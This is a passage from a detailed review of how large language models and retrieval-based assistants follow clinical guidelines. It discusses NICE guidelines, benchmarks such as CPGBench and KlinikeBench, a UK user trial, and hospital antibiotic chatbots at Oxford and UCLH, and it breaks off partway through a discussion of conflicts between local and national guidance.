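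A reply can also follow another country's guideline, so its score depends on the standard chosen. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted an existing set of health conversations for Japan and had to revise the scoring criteria as well as the language, for example replacing the American Heart Association's blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese guideline. CPGBench scores each reply against only one recommendation and doesn't pair conflicting recommendations from different countries, so it can't distinguish a model that tends to follow American guidance from one that can't recall the point at all.

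Other replies pass too easily. One guideline recommends promoting peer support for people starting injections for an eye disease. A reply passed because it told the patient that nervousness is normal and that many people become more confident after a few injections, although it never suggested talking to another patient. When a guideline advises against a treatment, a model can pass by not mentioning it.

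Some of these errors raise the scores and others lower them, so the true rate of sound advice could be higher or lower than the table implies. CPGBench also has no scores for doctors. In the nearest comparison, Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care doctors to manage 200 fictitious patients, including specialist and emergency cases. The doctors' unaided plans adhered to BMJ Best Practice 50.5% of the time. The two tests use different cases and marking, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 beats doctors, but it does make a score of 63% less alarming.

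### Guidelines newer than the model

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, yet it sometimes adhered to guidelines published later. The researchers read 20 such cases and found four explanations:

- New guidelines often repeat old advice. American guidance for the 2024–2025 flu season, like earlier editions, recommends vaccination for almost everyone aged six months or over.
- The advice may have appeared elsewhere first. NICE's 2025 advice that women who have had weight-loss surgery should contact their surgical unit about supplements when planning a pregnancy resembles a consensus paper from 2019.
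- Some recommendations need only tact, such as encouraging a reluctant person with a gambling problem to seek help.
- The marking was sometimes loose. GPT-4o passed a reply that mentioned "immunotherapy" when the recommendation was for tebentafusp, one particular immunotherapy.

A high score on a new guideline is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned it, and the recommendations that changed are a better test.

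### Superseded recommendations

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from urinary tract cancer. The 2024 European urology guideline suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition removed the suggestion after the drug's American approval for this cancer was withdrawn. A model that still proposes the drug could delay a better treatment.

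*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between successive editions of real guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the superseded one 25.3% of the time.

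Accuracy declined steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in training text because there has been less time for other documents to cite them. If so, a model may be inaccurate on a guideline published well before the model's training data ended.

When the question named the older guideline and its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as on the current one, so they were not simply recalling outdated guidance. They seem to retain a mix of editions without reliable dates, which fits the Lille finding that naming a guideline in the prompt made little difference.

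Earlier studies found that models favoured outdated knowledge more strongly. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed, and the models scored higher against the outdated answers than the current ones. Those questions came from systematic reviews (structured summaries of research), not guidelines. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o endorsed 90% of current recommendations on HIV and diabetes but rejected only 39.5% of outdated ones. Wu and colleagues wrote the outdated versions themselves, so GPT-4o can't have been remembering them. The result may have more to do with its tendency to agree with plausible statements.

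Search helps only modestly. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 tools for searching medical literature, accuracy on current recommendations changed by between −3.2 and +5.6 points. In one failure, the software found the right guideline but also fetched other documents that may have contradicted it. In the Google test, web search raised adherence to newly updated guidance by 4.6 points, much less than supplying the guidance itself did.

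Supplying the new text doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them each old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every part of the revision in only 77.9%.

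Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a much weaker model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically incorrect. Most of the failures did not repeat the old advice, which Qwen3-4B kept in just 5.9% of its answers. The model kept the old advice more often when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when the revision added a new one (3.0%). For NICE guidance, this suggests that a model may miss a change from "consider" to "offer" more easily than an entirely new recommendation.

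The experiment showed the model the old recommendation every time. A grounded assistant can avoid this if its corpus contains only current guidance, so keeping the corpus up to date matters as much as choosing the model.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published CPGBench scores for models released after August 2025. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest recent evidence. It tested 31 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on interviewing simulated patients and ordering tests. Claude Opus 5 did best overall, reaching the right diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 cases but completing everything the clinicians required in only 29.4%.

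The scoring method explains part of this apparent gap, another large one, between knowing and doing. A typical case required four questions and five actions, and missing any one of them meant failure. A model that got each of nine steps right 90% of the time, independently, would complete all nine in 39% of cases. Actions were still a real weakness, as Opus 5 completed all the required ones in 44.1% of cases, while covering 89.9% of the required questions on average. KlinikeBench doesn't test national guidelines, so it can't show whether newer models would follow NICE guidelines any better than GPT-5 did.

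### A trial with 1,298 people in the UK

CPGBench and KlinikeBench both use simulated patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which real people asked the questions. Three doctors prepared ten scenarios, drafted from Clinical Knowledge Summaries, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

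The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or the NHS website. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right course of action, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

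In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because people left out important details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. In one case, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

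The model here can often produce the recommended advice, but users do not end up with it, whereas in CPGBench the model itself fails to produce the advice. A better guideline corpus would do little for these users unless the assistant also asked the right questions, though it could prevent some errors about which country the user is in. In one conversation, a model gave a participant in this British study part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

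Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated ones, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real people did. The simulated participants' scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about CPGBench, because its patients are all synthetic. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, senior author Adam Mahdi argues that such systems need testing with diverse, real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials.

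The participants used models from 2024, and newer models may be better at drawing out missing details. The participants were also members of the public, while most assistants grounded in national guidelines are for clinicians, who know which details matter. When the nine doctors in the Google study saw AI recommendations, their adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because they left out less.

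## A retrieval system built on 300 NICE guidelines

In the tests so far, models followed a guideline best when a researcher supplied its text, and the researcher always picked the right document. A working assistant has only the user's question and must find the right passage among hundreds of guidelines. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, describe a RAG system, built mainly at University College London, that does this for NICE guidelines. Macia, Liddell and Doyle (2024), in *Conversational AI with large language models*, had already designed such an assistant for NICE guidance but left its evaluation for later. Earlier medical RAG systems mostly covered a single specialty, such as cancer or hepatitis C.

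### From NICE's files to 10,195 chunks

On 16 July 2025 the team downloaded 2,164 guidance documents through NICE's API and kept 300, all general guidelines on clinical, public health or social care. They left out the technology appraisals, so the system isn't a reliable guide to whether the NHS must fund a particular drug. The corpus also lacks the BNF and CKS.

The system's copy of the guidelines dates from the day they were downloaded, so it still contains the old recommendation 1.2.11 on hypertension, which NICE replaced in February 2026. Lewis and colleagues count easy updating among the system's strengths, but they tested only that copy.

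The files arrived as XML, a format that labels every heading, list and paragraph for software. The team converted them to Markdown, a simpler format that keeps headings, lists and tables in a form language models handle well. The guidelines average 9,611 words, which is too long to search as single units, so the software cut each one at its main headings. It then adjusted the pieces by length, counted in tokens (words or parts of words):

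- It split pieces of more than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, with an overlap of 50 tokens between neighbours.
- It merged pieces of fewer than 200 tokens with the text next to them.

This produced 10,195 chunks, or about 34 per guideline, with an average of roughly 280 words each.

A chunk with a single recommendation can match a narrow question closely but may lose the heading that shows which patients it covers, while a chunk of several pages keeps the heading but mixes too many topics to match any question well. At 280 words, a chunk will often hold several neighbouring recommendations. The software is therefore less likely to retrieve the blood pressure target for under-80s without the one for people of 80 and over, which was a concern earlier. The two recommendations are short and adjacent, so they would probably share a chunk unless a cut fell between them.

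### Searching by words and by meaning

For each question, the system runs two searches over the chunks. One uses BM25, a long-established keyword method that gives a chunk points for each word it shares with the question, with more points for rarer words. By the formula in the paper, a word that appears in 10 of the 10,195 chunks counts almost ten times as much as a word that appears in 5,000. Each repetition of a word within a chunk adds fewer points than the last. With the team's settings, a word that occurs ten times in a chunk of average length adds about 2.3 times as many points as a word that occurs once.

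BM25 suits medicine because drug names and diagnoses are rare, precise words. But it can't match a question about "high blood pressure" to a chunk that only uses the word "hypertension".

The other search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The team's main embedding model, Voyage-3-Large, turns each chunk and the question into separate lists of 2,048 numbers. The system multiplies the question's list by a chunk's list position by position and adds up the results (the dot product). All the lists have the same magnitude as vectors, so a higher total means the two texts are closer in meaning.

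A recommendation can be close in meaning to a question without applying to the patient. Lewis and colleagues illustrate a good match with a question about whether to consider catheter-delivered clot-dissolving treatment for someone who has had symptoms of a deep vein clot for the past month. They pair it with NICE's recommendation on that treatment, at a similarity of 0.95. The recommendation covers only people whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, so it doesn't support the treatment for this patient. The search has found the right passage, but the language model still has to apply the time limit.

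### Combining the two rankings

The two searches score chunks on different scales, so the system combines their rankings instead of their scores. The method, reciprocal rank fusion, comes from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. In the weighted version here, the score of a chunk *d* is

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{m} \frac{w_m}{k + \text{rank}_m(d)}$$

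where rank is the chunk's position in search *m*, *w* is the weight of that search, and *k* is a constant that limits the advantage of a very high position in one search.

Suppose both searches have a weight of 1 and *k* is 60, the value Cormack and colleagues used. A chunk that comes third in both searches scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. A chunk that comes first in one and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so the chunk with the more consistent rankings places higher.

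The NICE system's settings reverse this result. It gives embeddings a weight of 5 and BM25 a weight of 1, and sets *k* to 40. A chunk ranked first by embeddings and tenth by BM25 now scores 5/41 + 1/50 = 0.1420, while one ranked third by both scores 6/43 = 0.1395. Keyword search can still adjust the order, but embeddings have much more influence on it.

A reranker then reorders the best chunks, apparently the top 15. The embedding model processed each chunk before anyone asked the question, but the reranker processes the question and a chunk together, so it can detect whether the chunk answers that question. This is more accurate but slower, so the system doesn't rerank all 10,195 chunks.

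The system sends the top ten chunks to the language model along with the question. The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied NICE text, to be concise and to preserve any relevant tables. If nothing in the text is relevant, the model should reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." An answer takes about five to ten seconds and costs roughly one US cent.

### How often the search found the right chunk

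To test the search, the team needed thousands of questions for which the right chunk was known. They removed boilerplate such as lists of committee members, then asked GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to write a question for each remaining chunk that a professional or patient might realistically use to find its content. They set aside 15% of the 9,296 questions to tune BM25 and tested the search on the other 7,901. The search succeeded if it returned the chunk from which the question was written.

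The table below gives the share of questions for which the right chunk ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, across questions, of 1 divided by the right chunk's position, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5.

| Search method | MRR | First | Top 5 | Top 10 | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.625 | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% | 9,908 |
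| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.749 | 61.5% | 92.4% | 97.0% | 292 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.776 | 65.3% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 767 |
| Voyage-3-Large | 0.826 | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 251 |
| Voyage-3-Large + BM25 | 0.814 | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 185 |
| Voyage-3-Large + BM25, reranked | not given | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% | not given |

The MRR of 0.814 in the abstract was measured before reranking and the 81% for the first chunk after it, though the abstract presents them as if they described the same system.

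Adding BM25 keyword search to the embeddings slightly lowered the MRR and how often the right chunk ranked first. It raised how often the right chunk ranked in the top ten by 0.4 percentage points, or about 30 questions. Cormack and colleagues had found that fusion almost always beat the best single method, but here one search was much weaker than the other. The study has no result for embeddings with reranking but without BM25, so it doesn't show that the final system needs BM25.

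The reranker's effect also looks bigger than it is. It raised the share of right chunks in first place by 11 points, but the language model receives all ten chunks, and the share in the top ten rose by only 0.2 points. Reranking would matter more in a system that passed on only one or two chunks.

Qwen3, a small open model from Alibaba, came within 1.2 points of Voyage-3-Large's top-ten share. A hospital could run Qwen3 on its own computers. This matters because the tested system sends questions to outside companies, and users may include patient details in them.

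### Questions written from the answers

The main weakness of these figures is that each question came from the chunk the search had to find. A model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's terms and level of detail, which makes the passage easier to find. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may not represent those of real users. They also found that failures generally came from questions that weren't specific enough, which is only partly reassuring because busy people often ask vague questions.

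A study outside medicine suggests how much this can matter. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university on 1,851 generated questions and 322 that students had supplied in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 and were sometimes as short as "Timetable?". The right source was in the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. Combining embeddings with BM25 worked best on the generated questions but did not help with the students' questions.

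Doctors' questions are probably more specific than students', and a drug name is easier to search for than "timetable", so the NICE system's performance may drop less. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also suggests that generated questions can make retrieval look easier than it is, although systems ranked in a fairly similar order on generated and human questions. The 99.1% is therefore more useful for choosing between search methods than for predicting how often a GP would get the right passage.

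The test may also understate how well the system retrieves advice. Several chunks can contain the same advice, but the test accepted only the chunk each question was based on. For some of the roughly 70 questions whose chunk missed the top ten, the system may have retrieved another suitable passage.

### Faithfulness with and without the guideline text

To test the answers themselves, the team compiled 70 questions and reference answers by hand from NICE guidelines. They scored the models' answers with Ragas, a set of automated measures introduced in *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023). To measure faithfulness, a language model splits an answer into separate statements and checks each one against the supplied text. In this study, GPT-4.1-Mini did the checking.

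One of the 70 questions is which factors make a newborn more likely to develop significant jaundice. The reference answer lists four: birth before 38 weeks, a sibling who needed light treatment for jaundice, a mother who intends to breastfeed exclusively, and visible jaundice in the first 24 hours. An answer with all four factors and an invented fifth would score 4/5, or 0.8, while an answer with only the first three would score 3/3, or 1.

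| Model and set-up | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| O4-Mini, no guideline text | 34.8% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical model), no guideline text | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, web search limited to NICE's site | 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano with RAG | 98.3% |
| O4-Mini with RAG | 99.5% |

Lewis and colleagues describe the 64.7-point rise in faithfulness for O4-Mini as a dramatic reduction in hallucination. The improvement is real, but faithfulness measures whether a particular text supports each statement, so the initial score of 34.8% doesn't mean that the other 65.2% of statements were false. A model that answers from memory may add a correct fact from another guideline or from the BNF, which would be counted as unsupported. A model that has the text in its prompt has an advantage on such a test.

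Web search is the more useful comparison because a hospital could set it up with far less work. The advantage of RAG over web search falls to 11.2 points. O4-Mini scored 99.5% with RAG and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.3% with web search, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the models, such as how much they add beyond the source.

Meditron scored only 43%, although its developers train Meditron models on medical texts that include NICE guidelines. This fits the earlier finding that models recall individual guidelines poorly, but it is a small model, and a larger one might retain more.

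A high faithfulness score is weak evidence of a good search. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 whichever search method supplied the text. It rose to 0.978 with no text, because the scoring tool, DeepEval, only checked for contradictions and had nothing to compare the answers with. Ragas requires the text to support each claim, so it avoids this particular flaw.

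The NICE system also scored a perfect 1 on context precision, which Lewis and colleagues describe as the proportion of retrieved chunks that are relevant. Ragas' *Context Precision* instead defines it as a measure of how well relevant chunks are ranked above irrelevant ones, so one relevant chunk followed by nine irrelevant ones would score 1. The result therefore shows that the system ordered chunks well on these 70 questions. It can't confirm that the system prevents fabrication, though the abstract suggests it does.

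### How indentation changed a thyroid recommendation

O4-Mini fell half a percentage point short of a perfect score because three of its 70 answers scored 0.857, 0.875 and 0.9. If the other 67 scored 1, the average is 0.995.

The lowest score went to an answer about testing adults for thyroid problems. The tests involve TSH, a hormone from the pituitary gland that controls the thyroid, and two thyroid hormones that laboratories report as FT4 and FT3. Recommendation 1.2.9 in NICE's thyroid guideline has this layout, in paraphrase:

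Consider testing TSH and FT4 together for:

- adults with suspected pituitary disease
- children and young people.

If TSH is low, test FT3 as well.

The last sentence is outside the list, so it applies to both groups. If it were indented, it would belong to the second bullet and apply only to children and young people. O4-Mini correctly recommended testing FT3 in adults with suspected pituitary disease and low TSH. GPT-4.1-Mini, which scored the answer, applied the sentence only to children and marked the statement as unsupported.

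The mistake lowered the system's score by only a fraction of a point. But the model that writes the answers works from the same text and could make the same mistake, and then a doctor might not order the FT3 test for an adult who needs it. People who republish guidelines also change the layout. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, printed the FT3 sentence as a third bullet in its summary, as if it were another group of patients. Plain text without bullets or indentation is worse, because nothing separates the sentence from "children and young people" just before it. A developer who converts guidelines from XML should therefore compare the converted lists with NICE's pages.

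The same answer contains a small error that the scoring did not detect. NICE instructs clinicians to ask people with suspected thyroid problems about biotin, a supplement that can distort thyroid test results. O4-Mini listed this among things to "consider", which makes the instruction sound optional.

Lewis and colleagues correctly attribute the thyroid score to a misjudgement by the scoring model, but the other two low scores seem to reflect real errors. In an answer about urinary incontinence, O4-Mini wrote that clinicians should plan monitoring of the upper urinary tract before inserting an artificial sphincter, whereas NICE recommends monitoring after the operation. In an answer about mirror therapy for weakness after a stroke, O4-Mini wrote both "consider" and "offer", but the guideline has only "consider", the weaker of NICE's two terms. These errors are small, but they show that a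 model can change the strength of the advice even when the right passage is in its prompt.

### Ratings by seven NHS clinicians

Seven NHS clinicians also rated answers to the 70 questions from two versions of the system, one using O4-Mini and the other GPT-4.1. The clinicians worked in general practice, emergency medicine, general surgery, psychiatry, general medicine and neurology. They gave each answer 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if partial and 0 if wrong, and separately marked it as safe or unsafe.

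GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy, or about two partial answers in 70 for the average rater. It also gave 67% fewer unsafe answers than O4-Mini. Both models had the retrieved NICE text, so the 67% measures the effect of changing the model. The clinicians didn't rate any answers produced without RAG, so the study has no direct evidence that RAG makes answers safer. The absolute difference between the models may also be small, since a fall from three unsafe answers to one would be a 67% reduction.

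The unsafe answers came mainly from missing details, which faithfulness doesn't measure. This helps explain why O4-Mini scored 99.5% for faithfulness but gave more unsafe answers than GPT-4.1. In the jaundice example, a parent or junior doctor who reads the three correct factors has no way to tell that the fourth is missing.

Most of these omissions probably happened when the model wrote the answer, not during the search. The RAG systems scored a perfect 1 on context recall, which measures whether the retrieved text contains the content of the reference answer, so the missing details were apparently in the prompt. The instruction to be concise may have contributed, but the study didn't test a version without it. A developer could add a check that compares the answer with the retrieved recommendation and lists any missing conditions, exceptions or warnings.

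### Unanswerable questions and questions across guidelines

All 70 questions, like the 7,901 generated ones, had an answer in the corpus, so Lewis and colleagues did not properly test whether the system refuses when NICE has no relevant recommendation. The search, as they describe it, returns its ten best matches however poor they are, so the system will refuse only if the language model detects that none of them answers the question. If a doctor asks about a drug dose from the BNF, the search might return ten chunks that mention the drug without giving the dose.

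Such questions may be common. In the Warsaw study, Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of the students' questions to a single source, because the questions needed live or personal information or were too ambiguous. The figure for doctors could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be zero. A fair test would include questions that only the BNF, a local hospital guideline or a technology appraisal can answer, and would count both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

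Each of the 70 questions also drew on a single guideline, whereas many patients need several. If the 82-year-old woman with high blood pressure also had chronic kidney disease, her doctor would need two. The ten retrieved chunks could cover both, but the ranking does not guarantee this, and near-duplicate passages on blood pressure could fill the list. Alternatives include storing recommendations as a graph with links between them, as the SmartGuideline system does, or splitting the question into parts and searching for each one separately. Either would need testing on patients with more than one condition. Their guidelines may give conflicting advice, and the doctor would still have to decide between them even with a faithful summary of each.

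## Hospital assistants limited to local guidelines

Even a perfect search of NICE's guidelines would leave some hospital questions unanswered. For example, a junior doctor may need to know whom to call at night to drain fluid from a patient's abdomen. No national document contains that information, but her hospital's own guidelines, which are often based on NICE's, usually do. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes local guidelines as the main source that hospital doctors use.

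Teams at Oxford University Hospitals and University College London Hospitals (UCLH) have built assistants that answer only from local guidelines. The Oxford model writes its own answers, while the UCLH model only selects which lines of the guideline to display.

### What NICE leaves open on antibiotics

NICE's guideline on lower urinary tract infection tells prescribers to "take account of local antimicrobial resistance data" when they use its tables. For women aged 16 and over who are not pregnant, the first choices are nitrofurantoin and, if the risk of resistance is low, trimethoprim. Recent use of trimethoprim raises that risk, as does a high local rate of resistance, which a national table can't show. A hospital may also leave some of NICE's options off its formulary.

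*Recommended antimicrobial therapy for common inpatient infections* (Pan, Hills and colleagues, 2021) compared the antibiotic guidelines of 51 hospital trusts, the NHS bodies that run hospitals, for seven common infections. By early 2020, 98% of the trusts agreed with NICE on uncomplicated urinary infections and 90% on cellulitis, a skin infection, but only 43% agreed on severe pneumonia caught outside hospital. An assistant that used NICE alone would have contradicted the hospital's own advice on this type of pneumonia in more than half of the trusts.

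For pneumonia caught in hospital, agreement with NICE's guideline was only 27%, but this figure may be too low because Pan and colleagues compared each trust's advice for the most severe cases with co-amoxiclav, which the guideline then recommended for milder ones. The sample also heavily over-represents south-west England.

Pan and colleagues suggest that recommendations vary because resistance differs from place to place and because local infection teams hold different opinions where good evidence is lacking. An assistant limited to local guidelines may therefore give a recommendation that departs from NICE because of a consultant's preference rather than local resistance.

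### The Oxford antibiotic chatbot

*An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a RAG system restricted to Oxford University Hospitals' own guidance on infections. The system finds relevant sections by combining keyword matching with an embedding model for medical text, much as the NICE system does. If the guidelines don't cover the question, the chatbot should say so and advise the doctor to ask a specialist.

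The language model is gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The team ran it locally, so patient details in a question don't have to go to an outside company. However, running the model locally means the hospital can't use the most capable models, which are available only through their owners' services.

The team tested the chatbot on 200 simulated questions and 66 questions written by people. A language model judged the answers to the simulated questions, and at least two infection specialists reviewed each answer to the human-written ones. The team also put the simulated questions to models without access to the Oxford guidelines.

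| Questions | Model | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, attempted by the chatbot | gpt-oss-20b with Oxford guidelines | 162 of 186 (87%) |
| Simulated | gpt-oss-20b alone | 21 of 186 (11%) |
| Simulated | GPT-5.4 alone | 92 of 200 (46%) |
| Written by people, covered by the guidelines | gpt-oss-20b with Oxford guidelines | 46 of 57 (81%) |

The chatbot scored 81% on the full set of 200 simulated questions, counting the 14 it declined, while GPT-5.4 scored 46%. The chatbot used a small model given the relevant guideline pages, and GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model that wasn't given them. The test measured agreement with Oxford's guidelines, and trusts differ so much that some of GPT-5.4's "wrong" answers may have been acceptable in another hospital. The results also don't show how well GPT-5.4 would do with Oxford's guidelines in its prompt.

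The chatbot attempted 186 simulated questions and got 14 partly right and 10 (about 1 in 19) wrong. It did worse in complex cases, such as patients with poor kidney function. This is a serious weakness in a hospital, where many patients have poor kidney function, which often changes the drug or dose they need. Doctors are also more likely to look up complex cases than simple ones.

Ten of the 57 answers to questions written by people were partly correct. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that about 86% of answers had no incorrect content, while the others added incorrect information, including unsuitable antibiotics and wrong doses. A version that worked in several stages raised the fully correct share from 81% to 84%, and the typical answer took 15 seconds instead of 12.

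The other nine questions written by people were outside the guidelines, and the chatbot recognised only five of them as such. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 85%. The result is still discouraging, and it is some of the first evidence on a problem that the NICE system's evaluation did not test. Eyre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot needs more work and further safety mechanisms before routine use.

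### The UCLH system, which only copies

At UCLH, Ive and colleagues designed a system that answers doctors' questions with lines copied from the guidelines. They numbered the lines of each guideline and started each line with its section heading, so the heading still appears when a line is shown alone. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, picks a topic from a fixed list, reads the guideline for that topic, and outputs the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Ordinary software then prints those lines. This prevents the model from inventing advice such as a dose, although it can still pick the wrong line.

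Ive and colleagues tested this on six short guidelines, averaging 47 lines, which included ones on pancreatitis, low potassium and severe high blood pressure. Two of the researchers had marked the lines that answered each set question. The system returned every marked line (100% recall), but only 43% of the lines it returned were marked (43% precision). Precision was 10% for hot, swollen joints. When asked for the dose of an intravenous drug in a blood pressure emergency, the system listed the pressure targets for the next two days before the dose.

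The abstract's claim of 100% recall comes from an automatic test that ran each question five times and appears to have pooled the lines from those runs. Seven doctors then tried the system with a single run per question, and judged omissions by comparing each answer with what they had found in the guideline themselves. They found one major omission in 39 answers to set questions and another in 16 answers to their own questions. That is about 4% of the 55 answers, so the abstract's figure overstates the recall a doctor would see.

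Finding the answers to three questions took the doctors about 90 seconds by hand, including the search of the hospital intranet, and about 34 seconds with the system. They wanted to know why the system had chosen its lines, so the team showed them explanations from a related reasoning model. The doctors found minor flaws in four of 18 explanations and a major flaw in one. Displaying such explanations would also add generated text, which the system was designed to exclude.

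*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) extended the system to 25 UCLH guidelines and 96 questions. It used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which was told to include any line it was unsure about. Clinicians found no major omissions and eight minor ones, while 28 answers contained unnecessary material. When the prompt instead asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, 16 answers had major omissions. Asking for brevity was much more dangerous, which is consistent with the suspicion that the NICE system left out some details because its prompt told it to "be concise".

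The clinicians found no major omissions in 96 answers. This is a good result, though a true rate of up to about 3% could produce it by chance. They also judged four answers irrelevant to the question. None of these counted as a major omission, although an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the doctor asked for.

### Copied lines or written answers

Copying prevents invented text, but the copied text can still mislead. A line that gives a drug and dose may depend on a condition three lines above it. The *SafeLLM* prompt also instructs the model to choose the closest topic if none fits, with no option to decline. A question outside the library will therefore return approved text from the wrong guideline, which a tired doctor could easily trust. The Oxford chatbot did recognise some questions of this kind.

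Answers made of copied text are also long. On UCLH's short protocols, line selection produced answers of about 109 words, compared with 39 in the reference answers. On ten NICE guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, one model selected 441 words per answer, compared with 28 in the reference answers, which leaves the doctor with a lot to read. Tables and flowcharts are another difficulty, since the UCLH studies covered only text.

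The best argument for assistants that write answers is that clinicians misread guidelines. *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 45 clinicians to three ways of consulting one London hospital's antibiotic guidelines in simulated cases. Seven of the 15 clinicians using the hospital's PDFs followed the guideline exactly when prescribing, compared with 9 of 15 using an app that organised the same guidance by body system. All 15 did so using Ask Eolas, an assistant inside that app that writes a short answer and links to its source. Most of the errors with the PDFs were wrong doses or durations, often because the clinician had misread a flowchart or nested text.

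The trial was small, and its participants were volunteers recruited through the app's own mailing list. The paper reports p-values below 0.001, but Fisher's exact test on its counts gives about 0.002 against the PDFs and 0.02 against the app. The advantage is probably real, but less certain than the paper implies. The question is a practical one because about 80% of hospitals in England use the app to give staff their guidelines.

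Nobody has yet directly compared assistants that copy selected lines from guidelines with assistants that write their own answers. *SafeLLM* presents copying as an alternative to rewriting, but all its methods return guideline text. Waldock and colleagues compared written answers with whole documents, not with a few selected lines.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model writes the answer but must attach a short, exact quotation from the guideline to each clinical claim. Software can check that the quotation is in the guideline, and the doctor can check whether it supports the claim. Even an exact quotation may leave out an exception in the next sentence. For a phone number or a standard infusion, showing only copied lines seems safer. When a patient's kidney function changes the advice, the answer has to combine several lines, so a written answer with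 quotations is probably worth the added risk.

### When the hospital and NICE disagree

Suppose a 70-year-old woman in hospital has cystitis, a bladder infection. Her eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is 40. She took trimethoprim six weeks ago, and the laboratory has no urine result yet.

The patient's eGFR is below 45, the minimum at which NICE recommends nitrofurantoin as a first choice. NICE recommends trimethoprim only if the risk of resistance is low, and says that recent use makes a higher risk more likely. That leaves its second choices, pivmecillinam for three days or a single 3-gram dose of fosfomycin, subject to a check in the BNF for her kidney function.

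One hospital's guide, *UTI lower female not pregnant non severe*, cites the same NICE guideline but simplifies it. It recommends nitrofurantoin first and gives trimethoprim, 200 mg twice a day, as the alternative for patients with an eGFR below 45. That line omits NICE's condition about resistance. An assistant that followed the hospital's guidance exactly would offer this woman a drug that NICE's conditions probably rule out.

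A developer can handle this in three ways:

- **Local first.** The assistant answers trimethoprim. The Oxford and UCLH systems work this way, since they contain only local text. It suits hospitals whose infection team has studied local resistance, and it matches what senior colleagues will expect. But it also repeats any local oversimplification.
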